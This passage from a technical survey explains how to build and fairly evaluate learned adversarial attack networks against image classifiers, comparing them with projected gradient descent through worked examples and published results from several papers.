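For the cube, the most direct way to enforce the limit is to clip each output to the range from −δ to δ. Clipped outputs can lie exactly on the cube's faces and corners, but clipping can also stop the network from learning. Suppose δ = 0.2 and the network outputs 0.3 for a coordinate whose best value is −0.2. Clipping turns 0.3 into 0.2 and would do the same to 0.29, so the gradient for that output is zero and provides no signal to lower it.

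The problem is worse for a learned optimiser, which clips after every step. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on 20 steps of at most 2/255 with δ = 8/255, so a coordinate that starts at the centre can reach its limit in four steps. If the next step pushes past the limit, the clipped value no longer depends on the earlier steps, so no gradient from the final loss reaches them through that coordinate.

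Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with a straight-through estimator, which clips as usual but treats the slope of the clipping function as 1 when calculating gradients. In the example, training could then lower the output from 0.3 to −0.2. But if the best value were +0.2, training would keep raising the output beyond 0.2 without changing the attack.

Jiang and colleagues map each raw output z to δ·tanh(z), which stays strictly inside the limit. With δ = 0.2, the raw outputs (3, 4) become about (0.199, 0.200), which is close to a corner. The slope never reaches zero, but at 99% of the limit it is only about 2% of its value at the centre.

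Haldar and Song compute direction and length separately. For the cube, they divide the decoder's output by its length, multiply it by √D·δ, where D is the number of coordinates, and clip the result to ±δ. With two coordinates and δ = 0.2, scaling the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.170, 0.226), and clipping gives (0.170, 0.2). The distance from the centre of the cube to a corner is also √D·δ, so only an exactly diagonal direction reaches a corner.

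This is inconvenient because the worst-case perturbation for a linear loss is usually a corner. The shortfall can be small in two dimensions, where a direction one degree off the diagonal leaves one coordinate at 0.196. But with 784 pixels, the decoder must learn to make all its outputs the same size. If they vary like draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the average pixel reaches only about 63% of its limit.

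The scaler then multiplies the whole perturbation by a sigmoid, whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1, so even an exactly diagonal perturbation ends inside the cube. The sigmoid reaches 0.99 at an input of about 4.6, where its slope is only 4% of its maximum, so training slows near the limit. The scaler is still useful when the highest loss is inside the ball, because the best perturbation is then shorter than the limit. In the round ball, the factor √D would be a mistake, because it would allow lengths up to 0.283 for D = 2 and δ = 0.2.

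AdvGAN uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit. In Haldar and Song's description, its objective subtracts c·max(0, ‖λ‖₂ − δ), which is zero inside the ball. For a linear loss with gradient (2, 1), moving along the gradient raises the loss by √5, or about 2.24, per unit of length. With c = 2, this gain exceeds the penalty and the perturbation grows without limit, while with c = 3 the best length is exactly δ. The right value of c is harder to find for a deep network, whose steepest slope is usually unknown, and a generator that handles many inputs can still exceed the limit on some of them. A fair comparison with PGD would require projecting AdvGAN's outputs back onto the ball.

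### Which loss to maximise

Haldar and Song train their classification attack with cross-entropy, while Yang and colleagues use a margin loss when they compare their optimiser with hand-designed ones. The margin loss is

max over wrong classes i of zᵢ − z_y,

where zᵢ is the score of class i and z_y is the score of the true class. It is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest score, so its maximum over the ball settles whether an adversarial example exists. The maximum of cross-entropy doesn't always settle this when there are three or more classes, as the earlier example with losses of 1.61 and 0.80 showed.

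With two classes, both losses rise as the probability of the true class falls, so a pointwise attack has the same best perturbation under either. An attack network, however, maximises the average loss over inputs, and a higher average can come with fewer errors. Suppose one attack network produces cross-entropy losses of 5 and 0.1 on two inputs, while another produces 0.8 on both. The classifier is wrong when the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, with two classes. The first attack network therefore has the higher average loss, 2.55 compared with 0.8, but causes one error instead of two.

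Cross-entropy also gives little weight to inputs that the classifier gets right with high confidence. With two classes, the derivative of the loss with respect to the wrong class's score is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when the true class's score is 20 higher, and almost 1 when it is 20 lower. This matters less for signed PGD, which ignores the size of the gradient. But training an attack network adds up the raw gradients from many inputs, so inputs that already fool the classifier can dominate the update.

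The margin loss avoids this imbalance because its slope with respect to the lead is always 1, but it still rewards the network for widening a wrong class's lead on inputs that are already misclassified. Capping each input's margin at a small positive value would direct more of the training towards the remaining inputs.

### Haldar and Song's training loop

If the classifier is frozen, training the attack network is an ordinary maximisation. Yang and colleagues train their optimiser this way, and Hamm and Mehra test each finished classifier by training an AttNet against it. In adversarial training the classifier has to change as well. Haldar and Song alternate between the two networks in their Algorithm 1:

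1. Draw the starting parameters of both networks at random, uniformly between −1/√m and 1/√m for a layer with m inputs.
2. Hold the attack network fixed, perturb the training inputs with it, and change the classifier to lower its loss on them.
3. Hold the classifier fixed and change the attack network to raise the same loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The classification experiments use 100 rounds and the regression experiments 400, with one update of each network per round. Both networks learn with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. The learning rate, which sets the overall step size, is 0.001 for the classifier and 0.0002 for the attack network.

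The printed loop runs one round too many and updates each network twice per round, because its counters start at 0 and include the final value. The resulting 202 updates would still change the attack network very little. Adam usually moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per update, or about 0.04 in total, while the starting weights in a layer with 50 inputs range from −0.14 to 0.14. Each round therefore probably consists of many updates on small batches.

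Haldar and Song set the classifier's learning rate to five times that of the attack network. The min-max problem pairs each classifier with the best attack against it, which would call for giving the attack network the higher learning rate, or updating it several times for every classifier update. With their settings, the classifier could change before the attack network has learned to exploit its current weaknesses.

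### Does alternating training reach an equilibrium?

Haldar and Song expect this process to end at a Nash equilibrium, where neither the classifier nor the attack function can do better by changing alone. They rely on a classical result about zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But the classical theorems cover only certain games, such as finite games in which the players may choose at random, or games whose loss is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one. The loss of a deep network is generally neither convex in the classifier's weights nor concave in the attack network's.

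Hamm and Mehra point out that the order of play can matter. For a loss V(f, λ) they state that

max over λ of min over f of V ≤ min over f of max over λ of V.

On the left, the classifier responds to a known attack, and on the right, the attack responds to a known classifier. An equilibrium without random choices requires the two sides to be equal.

Even in a very small problem, the loss can depend on whether the model or the attack is chosen first. Suppose every clean input is 0, the true value is 0, and a model predicts x − u, where u is an adjustable offset. The attack adds λ, which can be anything from −1 to 1, so the squared error is (λ − u)². If λ is chosen first, the model can set u = λ and the loss is 0. If u is chosen first, the best offset is u = 0 and the worst-case loss is 1.

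No fixed pair of offset u and attack λ is an equilibrium here. The best offset against λ = 1 is 1, the best attack against that offset is −1, and the cycle continues. If the attacker instead picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average loss is 1 + u², which the model minimizes with u = 0, and this gives an equilibrium. But an attack network without randomness cannot mix attacks this way, because it always returns the same perturbation for the same input and label.

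Small gradient steps can miss the min-max solution to this problem. Suppose the model's offset u starts at 0 and the perturbation λ at 0.1, and both follow plain gradients, with the model learning five times as fast as the attack. The offset catches up with the perturbation, and both settle at 0.125 with a loss of zero. The flat training curve would look like convergence, but an attack of −1 would now cause a loss of about 1.27, compared with at most 1 under the min-max solution.

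Training can also fail to reach an equilibrium when one exists. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one player chooses u to minimise the product uv and the other chooses v to maximise it. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). The updates move u in proportion to −v and v in proportion to u, so from (1, 0) the path circles the equilibrium without approaching it. If both players update at once, each step moves the path slightly further out, but if they take turns, as in Algorithm 1, the path stays on a closed, slightly flattened loop.

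Hamm and Mehra's remedy is to choose the classifier with the attack's next update in mind. Write θ for the attack network's weights and V(f, θ) for the resulting loss. They have the classifier minimise

V(f, θ) + (σ/2)·‖∂V/∂θ‖₂²,

where σ is a positive constant. The added term is large when a small change in the attack network would raise the loss a lot. For the product uv it equals σu²/2, which pulls u towards zero. If both players update at once, the path then spirals into the equilibrium, provided σ is larger than the step size. It doesn't solve the offset problem, because the penalty is also zero when u = λ.

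Hamm and Mehra compared this method with plain alternation on MNIST, then trained a new AttNet against each finished classifier. At a radius of 0.4, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the classifier trained by plain alternation had an error rate of 89.7% under the new attack, compared with 36.4% for the one trained with the penalty. The two classifiers performed similarly at radii of 0.1 and 0.2, as they did on CIFAR-10.

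### Signs that training has failed

An attack network may learn to return much the same perturbation for every input with a given label. This is correct for logistic regression, but for most classifiers, adapting the perturbation to the input would raise the loss more. One test is to shuffle the perturbations among inputs with the same label. If the average loss stays the same, the network isn't adapting to the input. For the earlier loss F(x) = x₁ + x₂² with δ = 0.2, the best rule raises the average of x₂² by 0.24, and shuffling its outputs reduces the increase to 0.04. A network that always adds 0.2 to x₂ achieves 0.04 both before and after shuffling.

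A network may also use less than the full radius it is allowed. With Haldar and Song's output layer, for example, a scaler stuck at 0.5 uses only half of it. The average length of the perturbations shows this, but a short perturbation isn't always a mistake, since the highest loss may be inside the ball. A better check is to stretch each perturbation to the full radius and calculate the loss again. If the average loss rises, the network could have done better simply by using the full radius.

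Training can also produce an attack that works only on the training inputs. A direct generator is more at risk than a small learned optimiser, which applies the same rule to every coordinate and receives new gradients for every input. Yang and colleagues trained their optimiser on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or all 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 test images and then measured its strength on the full test set. The results were similar in all four cases. The run with 1,000 images gives the best evidence that the attack works on new inputs, because the optimiser had not been trained on 90% of the test images.

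When the classifier is changing as well, the attack may be out of date. Hamm and Mehra illustrated this with 80 rounds in which they attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM and then retrained it on clean and perturbed images. At a radius of 0.3, again on the scale from −1 to 1, the first retrained classifier misclassified 1.5% of the images perturbed to attack the original classifier, but 89.2% of those perturbed using its own weights. The next classifier had an error of 1.7% on this second attack, but 84.1% on the first.

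After 80 rounds, the error was 4.3% on new perturbations but still 35.2% on those from the first attack. A low loss under the current attack network may likewise mean only that the classifier has adapted to that network. One can test this by freezing the classifier and either training the attack network further or training a new one from scratch. If the loss rises substantially, the original network was missing stronger perturbations.

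## How to compare a learned attack with projected gradient flow

Testing a learned attack requires a numerical approximation of the projected gradient flow. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual choice, but its step size, starting point and stopping rule can determine which attack looks stronger.

### Holding everything else fixed

The tester first freezes the classifier, including parts that behave differently during training, such as dropout, which switches off random units. An attack network that trained alongside a changing classifier may be out of date, so it needs further training against the frozen one. Testing the attack network on a classifier it never trained against measures how well the attack transfers, not how closely it approximates the flow.

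Both attacks need the same loss, norm, radius, pixel limits and test inputs, and the attack network must not have trained on those inputs. The pixel scale must also match, because a radius of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 equals a radius of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a learned perturbation falls outside the allowed ball, the tester should project it back onto the ball. When the loss is linear, a perturbation 5% over the limit raises the loss 5% more than the same perturbation scaled down to the limit, which could hide a shortfall in the learned attack.

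### Making PGD follow the flow

PGD follows a flow closely only if the gradient changes little during each step. The tester can begin with steps of δ/4, then repeatedly halve the step size and double the number of steps until another halving changes the final losses by much less than the attack gap. The change must be small for individual inputs as well as on average, because a shorter step can send a few paths to different peaks while barely changing the mean. A longer run at the last step size then shows whether the paths had time to finish.

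Projected gradient descent approximates the flow in Haldar and Song's theory only if its steps follow the gradient itself, even in the cube. Steps that follow the gradient's sign approach the signed flow instead. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ2 length keeps the steps from becoming tiny without changing the path.

A full comparison for the ℓ∞ norm has three reference results:

- one run of short gradient steps from the clean input, as the stand-in for Haldar and Song's flow
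- one run of short signed steps from the clean input, as the stand-in for the signed flow
- the highest loss from many runs with random starts, as an estimate of the worst case

The tester should report how closely the attack network matches the flow separately from how far it falls short of the best restart, because a network could match the flow perfectly and still do worse than the best restart. The best restart can also miss the global maximum.

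Restarts can also make up for runs that are too short. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with signed PGD. The classifier's accuracy was 47.04% after one run of 20 steps, 45.29% after one run of 100 steps, and 45.21% after ten runs of 20 steps. The 100-step run did almost as well as the ten short runs with half the computation. The tester should therefore choose the run length before the number of restarts.

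### Cycles and flat loss curves

PGD with a fixed signed step often ends in a cycle. Some coordinates stay at the faces of the cube while others oscillate around their best values. Each step depends only on the current position, so a run that returns to an earlier point repeats the same steps forever.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) used this fact to save computation in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Their program stores a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, of every perturbation and ends the run when one recurs. They attacked 12 defended image classifiers with up to 1,000 steps of δ/4 per image. Stopping early didn't change the measured accuracies, and it reduced the number of steps by 90–96% for eight classifiers, 42% and 46% for two, and less than 2% for the other two. The method only works if the classifier always gives the same output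 for the same input and the attack has no momentum, which would make a step depend on earlier ones.

Once PGD starts to cycle, more steps of the same size are useless, but it may not have reached a peak. For example, the earlier loss F(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 5x₂² has a maximum of 0.25 in the square with δ = 0.2. Signed steps of 0.06 from the origin eventually alternate between x₂ = 0.06 and x₂ = 0.12, where the losses are 0.242 and 0.248. Steps of 0.015 alternate between 0.09 and 0.105, where the losses are 0.2495 and 0.2499. To approximate the flow, the tester should start again from the clean input with a shorter step, because large early steps may have led the path into the wrong basin.

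When PGD cycles, its last point may not have the highest loss. With steps of 0.06, the loss is 0.248 after 20 steps and 0.242 after 21. If the aim is to find the highest loss, PGD should therefore return the best point along its path.

A flat loss curve is also weak evidence of convergence. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD's path for 3,000 correctly classified images on each of three small classifiers of clothing pictures. Each path had 20 signed steps of δ/4 from one random start, and the mean loss flattened before the end. Durgule concludes that 20 steps were enough for approximate convergence, but paths that cycle could produce the same flat curve. Repeating the attack with shorter steps would help distinguish convergence from cycling.

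Recording the path also shows whether the steps are short enough to follow a flow. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for a classifier adversarially trained at radius 0.1, but only 0.198 for one trained at radius 0.2, which corresponds to a turn of almost 80 degrees in a single step. Such steps are too long to follow a flow, though they may still make a strong attack.

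Durgule also argues that the mean loss does not reliably show how robust a classifier is, but the evidence comes from attacks of different radii. At radius 0.1, the two adversarially trained classifiers had similar mean losses at the end of the attack, 0.388 and 0.440. Their accuracies were very different at radius 0.2, at 8.35% and 68.24%, but similar at radius 0.1, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The contrast is therefore mostly due to the change of radius, and a tester should compare losses and accuracies at the same radius.

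### Why PGD must not stop at the first error

In Haldar and Song's classification experiments, PGD stops on an input as soon as the classifier gets it wrong, while the attack network trains only on the loss. Stopping early makes sense for counting errors, because each input counts at most once. It also saves a lot of computation. In the experiments of Doldo and colleagues, PGD took a median of two or three steps, depending on the classifier, on the images where it fooled the classifier. Those runs began at the clean image, so after three steps of δ/4 no pixel had changed by more than three quarters of the allowed amount.

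Stopping PGD at the first error also makes a comparison of losses meaningless. Suppose there are two classes, so the answer is wrong when the loss is above about 0.69, and five steps of PGD on one input would give losses of 0.3, 0.5, 0.75, 1.4 and 2.2. A run that stops at the first error returns 0.75. A learned attack with a loss of 1.5 then appears to beat PGD by 0.75, although its loss is 0.7 lower than PGD would have reached in all five steps.

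The tester should run PGD to the end and record both the highest loss on the path and whether any point on it fooled the classifier. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD code in three popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, already runs to the end because it doesn't check for success along the way. Counting a success at any step gives PGD many attempts, while the attack network has only one. A white-box attacker can test every point, but the error rate at PGD's final point is also worth reporting.

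### Measuring the gap

The basic measure is the attack gap on each input. The following example has four inputs, and the last column gives the higher of the two losses.

| Input | PGD loss | Learned loss | Attack gap | Best known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 1.125 | 1.025 | 0.1 | 1.175 |

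The learned attack's mean loss is 91% of PGD's but only 87% of the mean best known loss. PGD reaches 96% of the mean best known loss because the learned attack finds a higher loss than PGD on input D. The true worst-case losses may be higher than the best known ones, so the learned attack's mean loss is at most 87% of the true worst-case mean.

These percentages include loss that was there before the attack. If every clean input had a loss of 0.3, the learned attack would have raised the mean loss by 0.725 and PGD by 0.825. The learned attack's increase would then be 88% of PGD's, compared with 91% for total loss. Reporting the mean clean loss lets readers make this correction.

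The mean gap is 0.1, but the gap on input C is 0.5, so the tester should also report the spread of the gaps and how often each attack does better. Here PGD does better on two inputs, the learned attack does better on one, and they tie on one. The error rates don't distinguish the attacks in this case because, with two classes, both fool the classifier on A, B and C, so each has an error rate of 75%.

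Four inputs are far too few to establish a mean gap of 0.1, because the gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.29, which gives the mean a standard error of 0.15. With 1,000 inputs and the same spread, the standard error would be about 0.009. The standard error reflects only the choice of test inputs. Training the attack network several times from different random initial weights shows how much the result depends on the training run.

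Comparing the directions of the two perturbations can help explain a gap between the attacks, and cosine similarity is the natural measure. For PGD, the direction is that of its total displacement, since the gradient at the clean input gives only the first step. If both perturbations are corners of the cube and have the same sign at 80% of the pixels, their cosine similarity is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Cosine similarity between the network's perturbation and PGD's is a poor measure of how close their losses are. For the earlier loss F(x) = x₁ + x₂² with δ = 0.2, at an input with x₂ = 0.01, PGD adds (0.2, 0.2), while a network might add (0.2, −0.2). The cosine similarity is 0, yet the losses differ by only 0.008. A perturbation that points in the same direction as PGD's but is half as long has a cosine similarity of 1, yet it increases a linear loss by only half as much.

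### AttackBench and the best known attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) also uses the best known result on each input as its reference. It compares 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its measure, optimality, is based on the size of the perturbation instead of the loss.

For each image, an attack looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. The accuracy that remains at each radius forms a curve, and a stronger attack leaves a smaller area A under it. Let A* be the area when the smallest perturbation found by any attack is used for each image, r the radius at which that combination has fooled the classifier on every image, and a the accuracy without an attack. Then

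optimality = (a·r − A) / (a·r − A*).

Suppose a classifier classifies three images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations that fool it have sizes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The attack under test needs perturbations of size 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Then r = 0.4, A is about 0.267 and A* is about 0.233, so the optimality is 0.133/0.167, or 80%.

For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, PGD scored 93.2% on average. Auto-PGD, a variant with momentum that shortens its steps when progress stalls, scored 97.5%. No attack reached 100%, and none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. PGD was therefore close to the best known attack on these classifiers, but a learned attack that only matched PGD could still have been improved.

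This measure doesn't work well for an attack network trained for one radius, because the curve requires attacks at many radii. The ratio of losses at a fixed radius, as in the table above, is more practical. The attacks used to determine the best known loss should include the learned attack, since otherwise its ratio could exceed 100%.

Cinà and colleagues also found large differences between implementations of the same attack. For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code, which used a different loss by default. To judge a result, readers therefore need to know the attack's code and settings as well as its name.

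### Continuing the climb from the learned output

Starting PGD from the learned perturbation tests whether the network has reached a peak. Write λ_cont for the best perturbation on this continued path. The attack gap then splits into two parts:

F(x + λ_PGD) − F(x + λ_net) = [F(x + λ_PGD) − F(x + λ_cont)] + [F(x + λ_cont) − F(x + λ_net)].

The first bracket is the difference in loss between the points where the two climbs end. The second is the increase missed by stopping short. On input C, PGD's loss is 2.0 and the learned loss is 1.5. If continuing the climb from the network's perturbation raises the loss only to 1.6, then 0.1 of the gap comes from stopping short and 0.4 from climbing towards a lower peak. If it raises the loss to 2.0, the network's perturbation was in a good region but short of the peak.

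The continued run may also beat PGD from the clean input. In the one-dimensional counterexample to Theorem 2.1, the flow ends with a loss of 0.54. If a network output +0.9, the loss would already be about 0.90, and PGD from there would reach the true maximum of 1.17.

Any higher losses found this way belong in the best known column. If continuing raised the loss on input D from 0.6 to 0.7, the mean best known loss would become 1.2, and the learned attack's share of it would fall from 87% to 85%.

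### Checking for masked gradients

PGD and an attack network can also give similar results because both have failed. A classifier masks its gradients if they are zero, noisy or misleading even though damaging perturbations exist. For example, a classifier that rounds its inputs to a few coarse levels has a zero gradient almost everywhere. PGD would stay at the clean input and the attack network would receive no training signal, so the attack gap could be close to zero even if the worst-case loss were high.

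*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the advice of Carlini and colleagues (2019) for avoiding such mistakes, which is to adapt the attack to the defence, use several different attacks, and check that they have converged. The paper follows this advice by using AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*.

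Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the classifier's scores but not its gradients. Croce and Hein count an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. They found that some attacks fail badly on certain classifiers, and that attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images.

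One version of Auto-PGD maximises cross-entropy, which can stop working when the scores are very large. If the true class has a score of 500 and the other classes have 300 and 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of a wrong answer to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. The other version uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, as Cinà and colleagues explain in the 2024 preprint of *AttackBench*. This loss is the highest wrong score minus the true score, divided by the difference between the largest and third-largest scores. Here that is (300 − 500)/(500 − 100) = −0.5, and scores of 5, 3 and 1 would give the same value. The loss needs at least three classes, so a tester with a two-class problem could use the margin loss instead.

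AutoAttack is mainly useful for counting errors, because only one of its attacks, a version of Auto-PGD, maximises cross-entropy. To compare losses, the tester should run that attack on every input and include its results when finding the highest known loss for each. The tester should also run ordinary PGD, because Doldo and colleagues found this version of Auto-PGD weaker than fixed-step PGD on five of seven CIFAR classifiers, by 7 to 11 percentage points on four of them. Cinà and colleagues rank Auto-PGD higher, and differences in code or settings might explain the disagreement.

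If Square Attack causes more errors than PGD, the gradients are probably masked, and a small attack gap means little. The opposite result is reassuring but not conclusive, so perturbations computed on a second network are a useful further check. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier whose internal state starts at random. Its accuracy was 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for random classifiers and 81.81% under the gradient-free Square Attack. Perturbations computed on a different network, without the tested classifier's gradients, reduced accuracy to 70.59%, so Habibi and colleagues don't treat the AutoAttack result as the worst case.

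### Counting the computation

To find how many inputs an attack network must handle before it saves computation, let one unit be a forward and backward pass through the classifier for one input. If training costs T units, PGD costs K units per input, and the network costs c units per input, the two methods cost the same after

N = T / (K − c)

inputs. Suppose the attack network is as large as the classifier and trains for 100 passes over 10,000 examples. Each training example needs a forward and backward pass through both networks, so T is about 2 million. Producing a perturbation takes only a forward pass through the attack network, or roughly a third of a unit. Against PGD with 20 steps, the break-even point is about 102,000 inputs. Against ten restarts of 20 steps, it is about 10,000.

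The result depends heavily on how efficiently the tester runs PGD. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, Doldo and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps per image, but stopping once PGD caused an error or entered a cycle reduced the average to about 26. In the example, the break-even point is about 2,000 inputs if PGD runs all 1,000 steps and about 78,000 if it averages 26. The lower average applies only when counting errors, since comparing losses requires running PGD past the first error.

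The tester should also compare how much computation the two attacks need to reach the same strength. If PGD matches the learned attack's mean loss in only three steps, then K is 3, and the break-even point rises to 750,000 inputs. A learned optimiser needs a classifier gradient at every step, so it saves computation only if it reaches the same loss in fewer steps than PGD.

Counting passes leaves out some of the work, such as moving data or choosing the next step, so Cinà and colleagues also report running time. T should also include failed training runs and the search for good settings. If the classifier changes, any retraining of the attack network adds to T.

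## What the published comparisons found

Haldar and Song compared a learned attack with PGD, which approximated projected gradient flow, on two-dimensional inputs. The image experiments in this section date from 2017 to 2020 and were mostly meant to develop an attack for adversarial training that was stronger or needed less computation. Their results are error rates or accuracies instead of losses, so they measure how often an attack succeeds, which is only indirectly related to the attack gap.

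### Haldar and Song's experiments

Haldar and Song used four synthetic datasets of points in the plane: circles, streaks, moons and polynomials. On each, they trained a classifier f together with an attack network, and trained a second classifier of the same design, f_PGD, against PGD. The radius was δ = 0.2, in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm. PGD took 50 steps of 0.01 from each of ten starting points and kept the result with the highest loss. Crossing the cube from one face to the opposite one takes 40 steps, so 50 is enough. They present the results as plots without tables, so readers have to judge the gaps by eye.

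One set of plots uses arrows to show the gradient of the loss and the direction of the learned attack at points on a grid. In the ℓ2 case, the two sets of arrows are almost the same. In the ℓ∞ case, the gradient turns smoothly from point to point, while the learned arrows all lie along diagonals. Haldar and Song consider both patterns consistent with projected gradient flow, which should resemble the gradient field in a round ball and follow the sides of a cube once it reaches them.

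A one-step attack would explain both patterns equally well. FGSM moves along a diagonal wherever neither gradient component is zero, and its ℓ2 counterpart moves exactly along the gradient. The flow's overall direction differs from theirs mainly where the gradient turns inside the ball. For the earlier loss F(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 5(x₁ − 2x₂)², the gradient at the clean input points up and to the right, but the flow ends at the bottom right corner. At such an input, a learned arrow that matched FGSM's would be evidence that the network had not learned the flow. Plotting the flow's total displacement next to the learned arrows would have distinguished the two explanations.

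The loss curves cover both classifiers under three attacks: the learned attack, PGD and FGSM. Haldar and Song's main result is f under the learned attack, with f_PGD under PGD as the baseline, and they report that the losses converge. Because these pairings differ in both classifier and attack, this doesn't show how close the learned attack comes to PGD. For example, if f had a loss of 0.5 under the learned attack and 0.8 under PGD, and f_PGD had a loss of 0.5 under PGD, the two curves would meet at 0.5 even though the learned attack fell 0.3 short of PGD on f. Measuring closeness requires comparing the two attacks on f, and Haldar and Song give no number for that comparison.

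Haldar and Song's early stopping rule affects even that comparison, because it limits PGD's loss on successful attacks but doesn't limit the loss of the learned attack. They mention this difference when explaining why the results diverge, but they still compare the losses. If they used the same rule while training f_PGD, that classifier also learned from milder perturbations than full PGD would have produced.

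Early stopping does not lower PGD's error rate, so the error rates are more reliable here. The learned attack caused fewer errors than PGD on circles and streaks, and a comparable number on moons. For polynomials, Haldar and Song discuss only the classifiers. The classifier f did better against FGSM, and f_PGD did slightly better against PGD.

PGD may also have been weaker than it should have been in the ℓ2 experiments. Haldar and Song give the signed-step formula for all their PGD attacks, including the ℓ2 ones. For a linear loss with gradient (2, 1), signed steps move equally far in both coordinates, so after projection they settle at (0.141, 0.141) instead of the worst case, (0.179, 0.089). The loss rises by 0.424 instead of 0.447, which is only 5% less, but the shortfall approaches 29% when the gradient lies almost along one axis. If their code follows the printed formula, a learned attack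 could match PGD in these experiments without reaching the worst case, even for a linear loss.

The same formula matters for their two regression datasets, Boston house prices and diabetes progression, where they used ℓ2 attacks and squared error. Regression attacks can't stop at a misclassification, so the losses are easier to compare. These losses again approached those of the PGD-trained baseline. Haldar and Song also say, without giving figures, that the learned attack is stronger than PGD at larger radii. This is surprising because PGD's gradient depends on the true value, which their regression attack network doesn't receive. One possible explanation is that the PGD baseline was weak. With ten or more inputs and gradient components that vary like draws from a normal distribution, signed steps in an ℓ2 ball achieve only about 80% of the possible rise in a linear loss.

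### Attack networks without gradients at test time

A fairer test is to freeze the classifier, train an attack network against it, and run PGD on the same classifier. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, did this for three classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. One was trained normally, one on PGD perturbations, and one jointly with an attack network. The radius δ was 8/256 in the ℓ∞ norm, and PGD took ten steps of size δ/4 from one random start.

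The attack networks differed in what they received as input. A wide version and a narrow one took the image without its label. Another took only the label, so it could produce just ten perturbations, one per class. The last took only random noise. The table gives the accuracy under each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Ordinary training | PGD training | Joint training |
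|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.59% | 75.30% | 91.08% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1.32% | 41.16% | 44.28% |
| Network given the image, wide | 6.08% | 71.26% | 53.68% |
| Network given the image, narrow | 31.07% | 72.74% | 74.66% |
| Network given only the label | 11.17% | 70.15% | 81.46% |
| Network given only noise | 45.27% | 74.13% | 85.91% |

On the ordinary classifier, the wide network achieved 95% of the accuracy drop that PGD caused, and the network with only ten perturbations achieved 89%. An undefended classifier is so easy to fool that success against it is weak evidence that a network has learned to adapt its perturbation to the image.

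The PGD-trained classifier was a much harder target. PGD lowered its accuracy by 34 percentage points, while the wide network lowered it by 4 and the label-only network by 5. Wang and Yu suggest that the classifier was too robust for the networks to learn much from it, but PGD's success shows that many effective perturbations existed. The label-only network's small lead suggests that not knowing the label was part of the difficulty. A network that sees only the image has to guess the class, and even the classifier was wrong on a quarter of the clean images.

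These figures put a lower limit on the wide network's shortfall, because every adversarial example that PGD finds is real. On the PGD-trained classifier, the wide network therefore missed adversarial examples within the ball for at least 30% of the test images. The comparison doesn't show why. The network may have been too small or poorly trained, or the best perturbation may be too hard to predict from the image alone.

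Hamm and Mehra gave AttNet both the image and the label but compared it only with FGSM. The table gives error rates on MNIST, where a higher rate means a stronger attack. The radius is 0.2, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. For each classifier, the FGSM column gives the highest error from any FGSM attack Hamm and Mehra tried, including attacks computed on earlier classifiers.

| Classifier | Highest error under FGSM | Error under AttNet |
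|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3% | 99.9% |
| One round of FGSM training | 81.6% | 89.7% |
| 80 rounds of FGSM training | 13.1% | 100.0% |
| FGSM training with a gradient penalty | 8.5% | 95.6% |

AttNet broke two classifiers that looked robust to FGSM. This shows that those classifiers were not robust, but it doesn't show that AttNet is close to the worst case in general, because FGSM is an especially poor reference for classifiers trained against it. At a radius of 0.4, for example, FGSM computed on the classifier from round 80 caused an error of only 3.1% on that classifier, while perturbations computed on the original, undefended classifier caused an error of 68.8%. A gap this large means that the round-80 classifier's own gradients are misleading. FGSM uses the gradient only at the clean image, whereas AttNet's training uses gradients at perturbed images, as PGD does, so PGD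 might have broken these classifiers too.

On CIFAR-10, the order was reversed for the undefended classifier. At a radius of 0.05, FGSM caused an error of 76.6% and AttNet only 50.4%, compared with 22.2% on clean images. AttNet missed adversarial examples that a single gradient step found for at least 26% of the images. It did better than FGSM on some FGSM-trained classifiers at larger radii. At 0.08, AttNet caused an error of 79.7% on the classifier from the fortieth round of FGSM training, compared with 33.8% for FGSM. Hamm and Mehra conclude that learned and gradient-based attacks have different strengths. The results support this for AttNet and FGSM, but do not show how AttNet would compare with PGD.

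### Attack networks with gradients at test time

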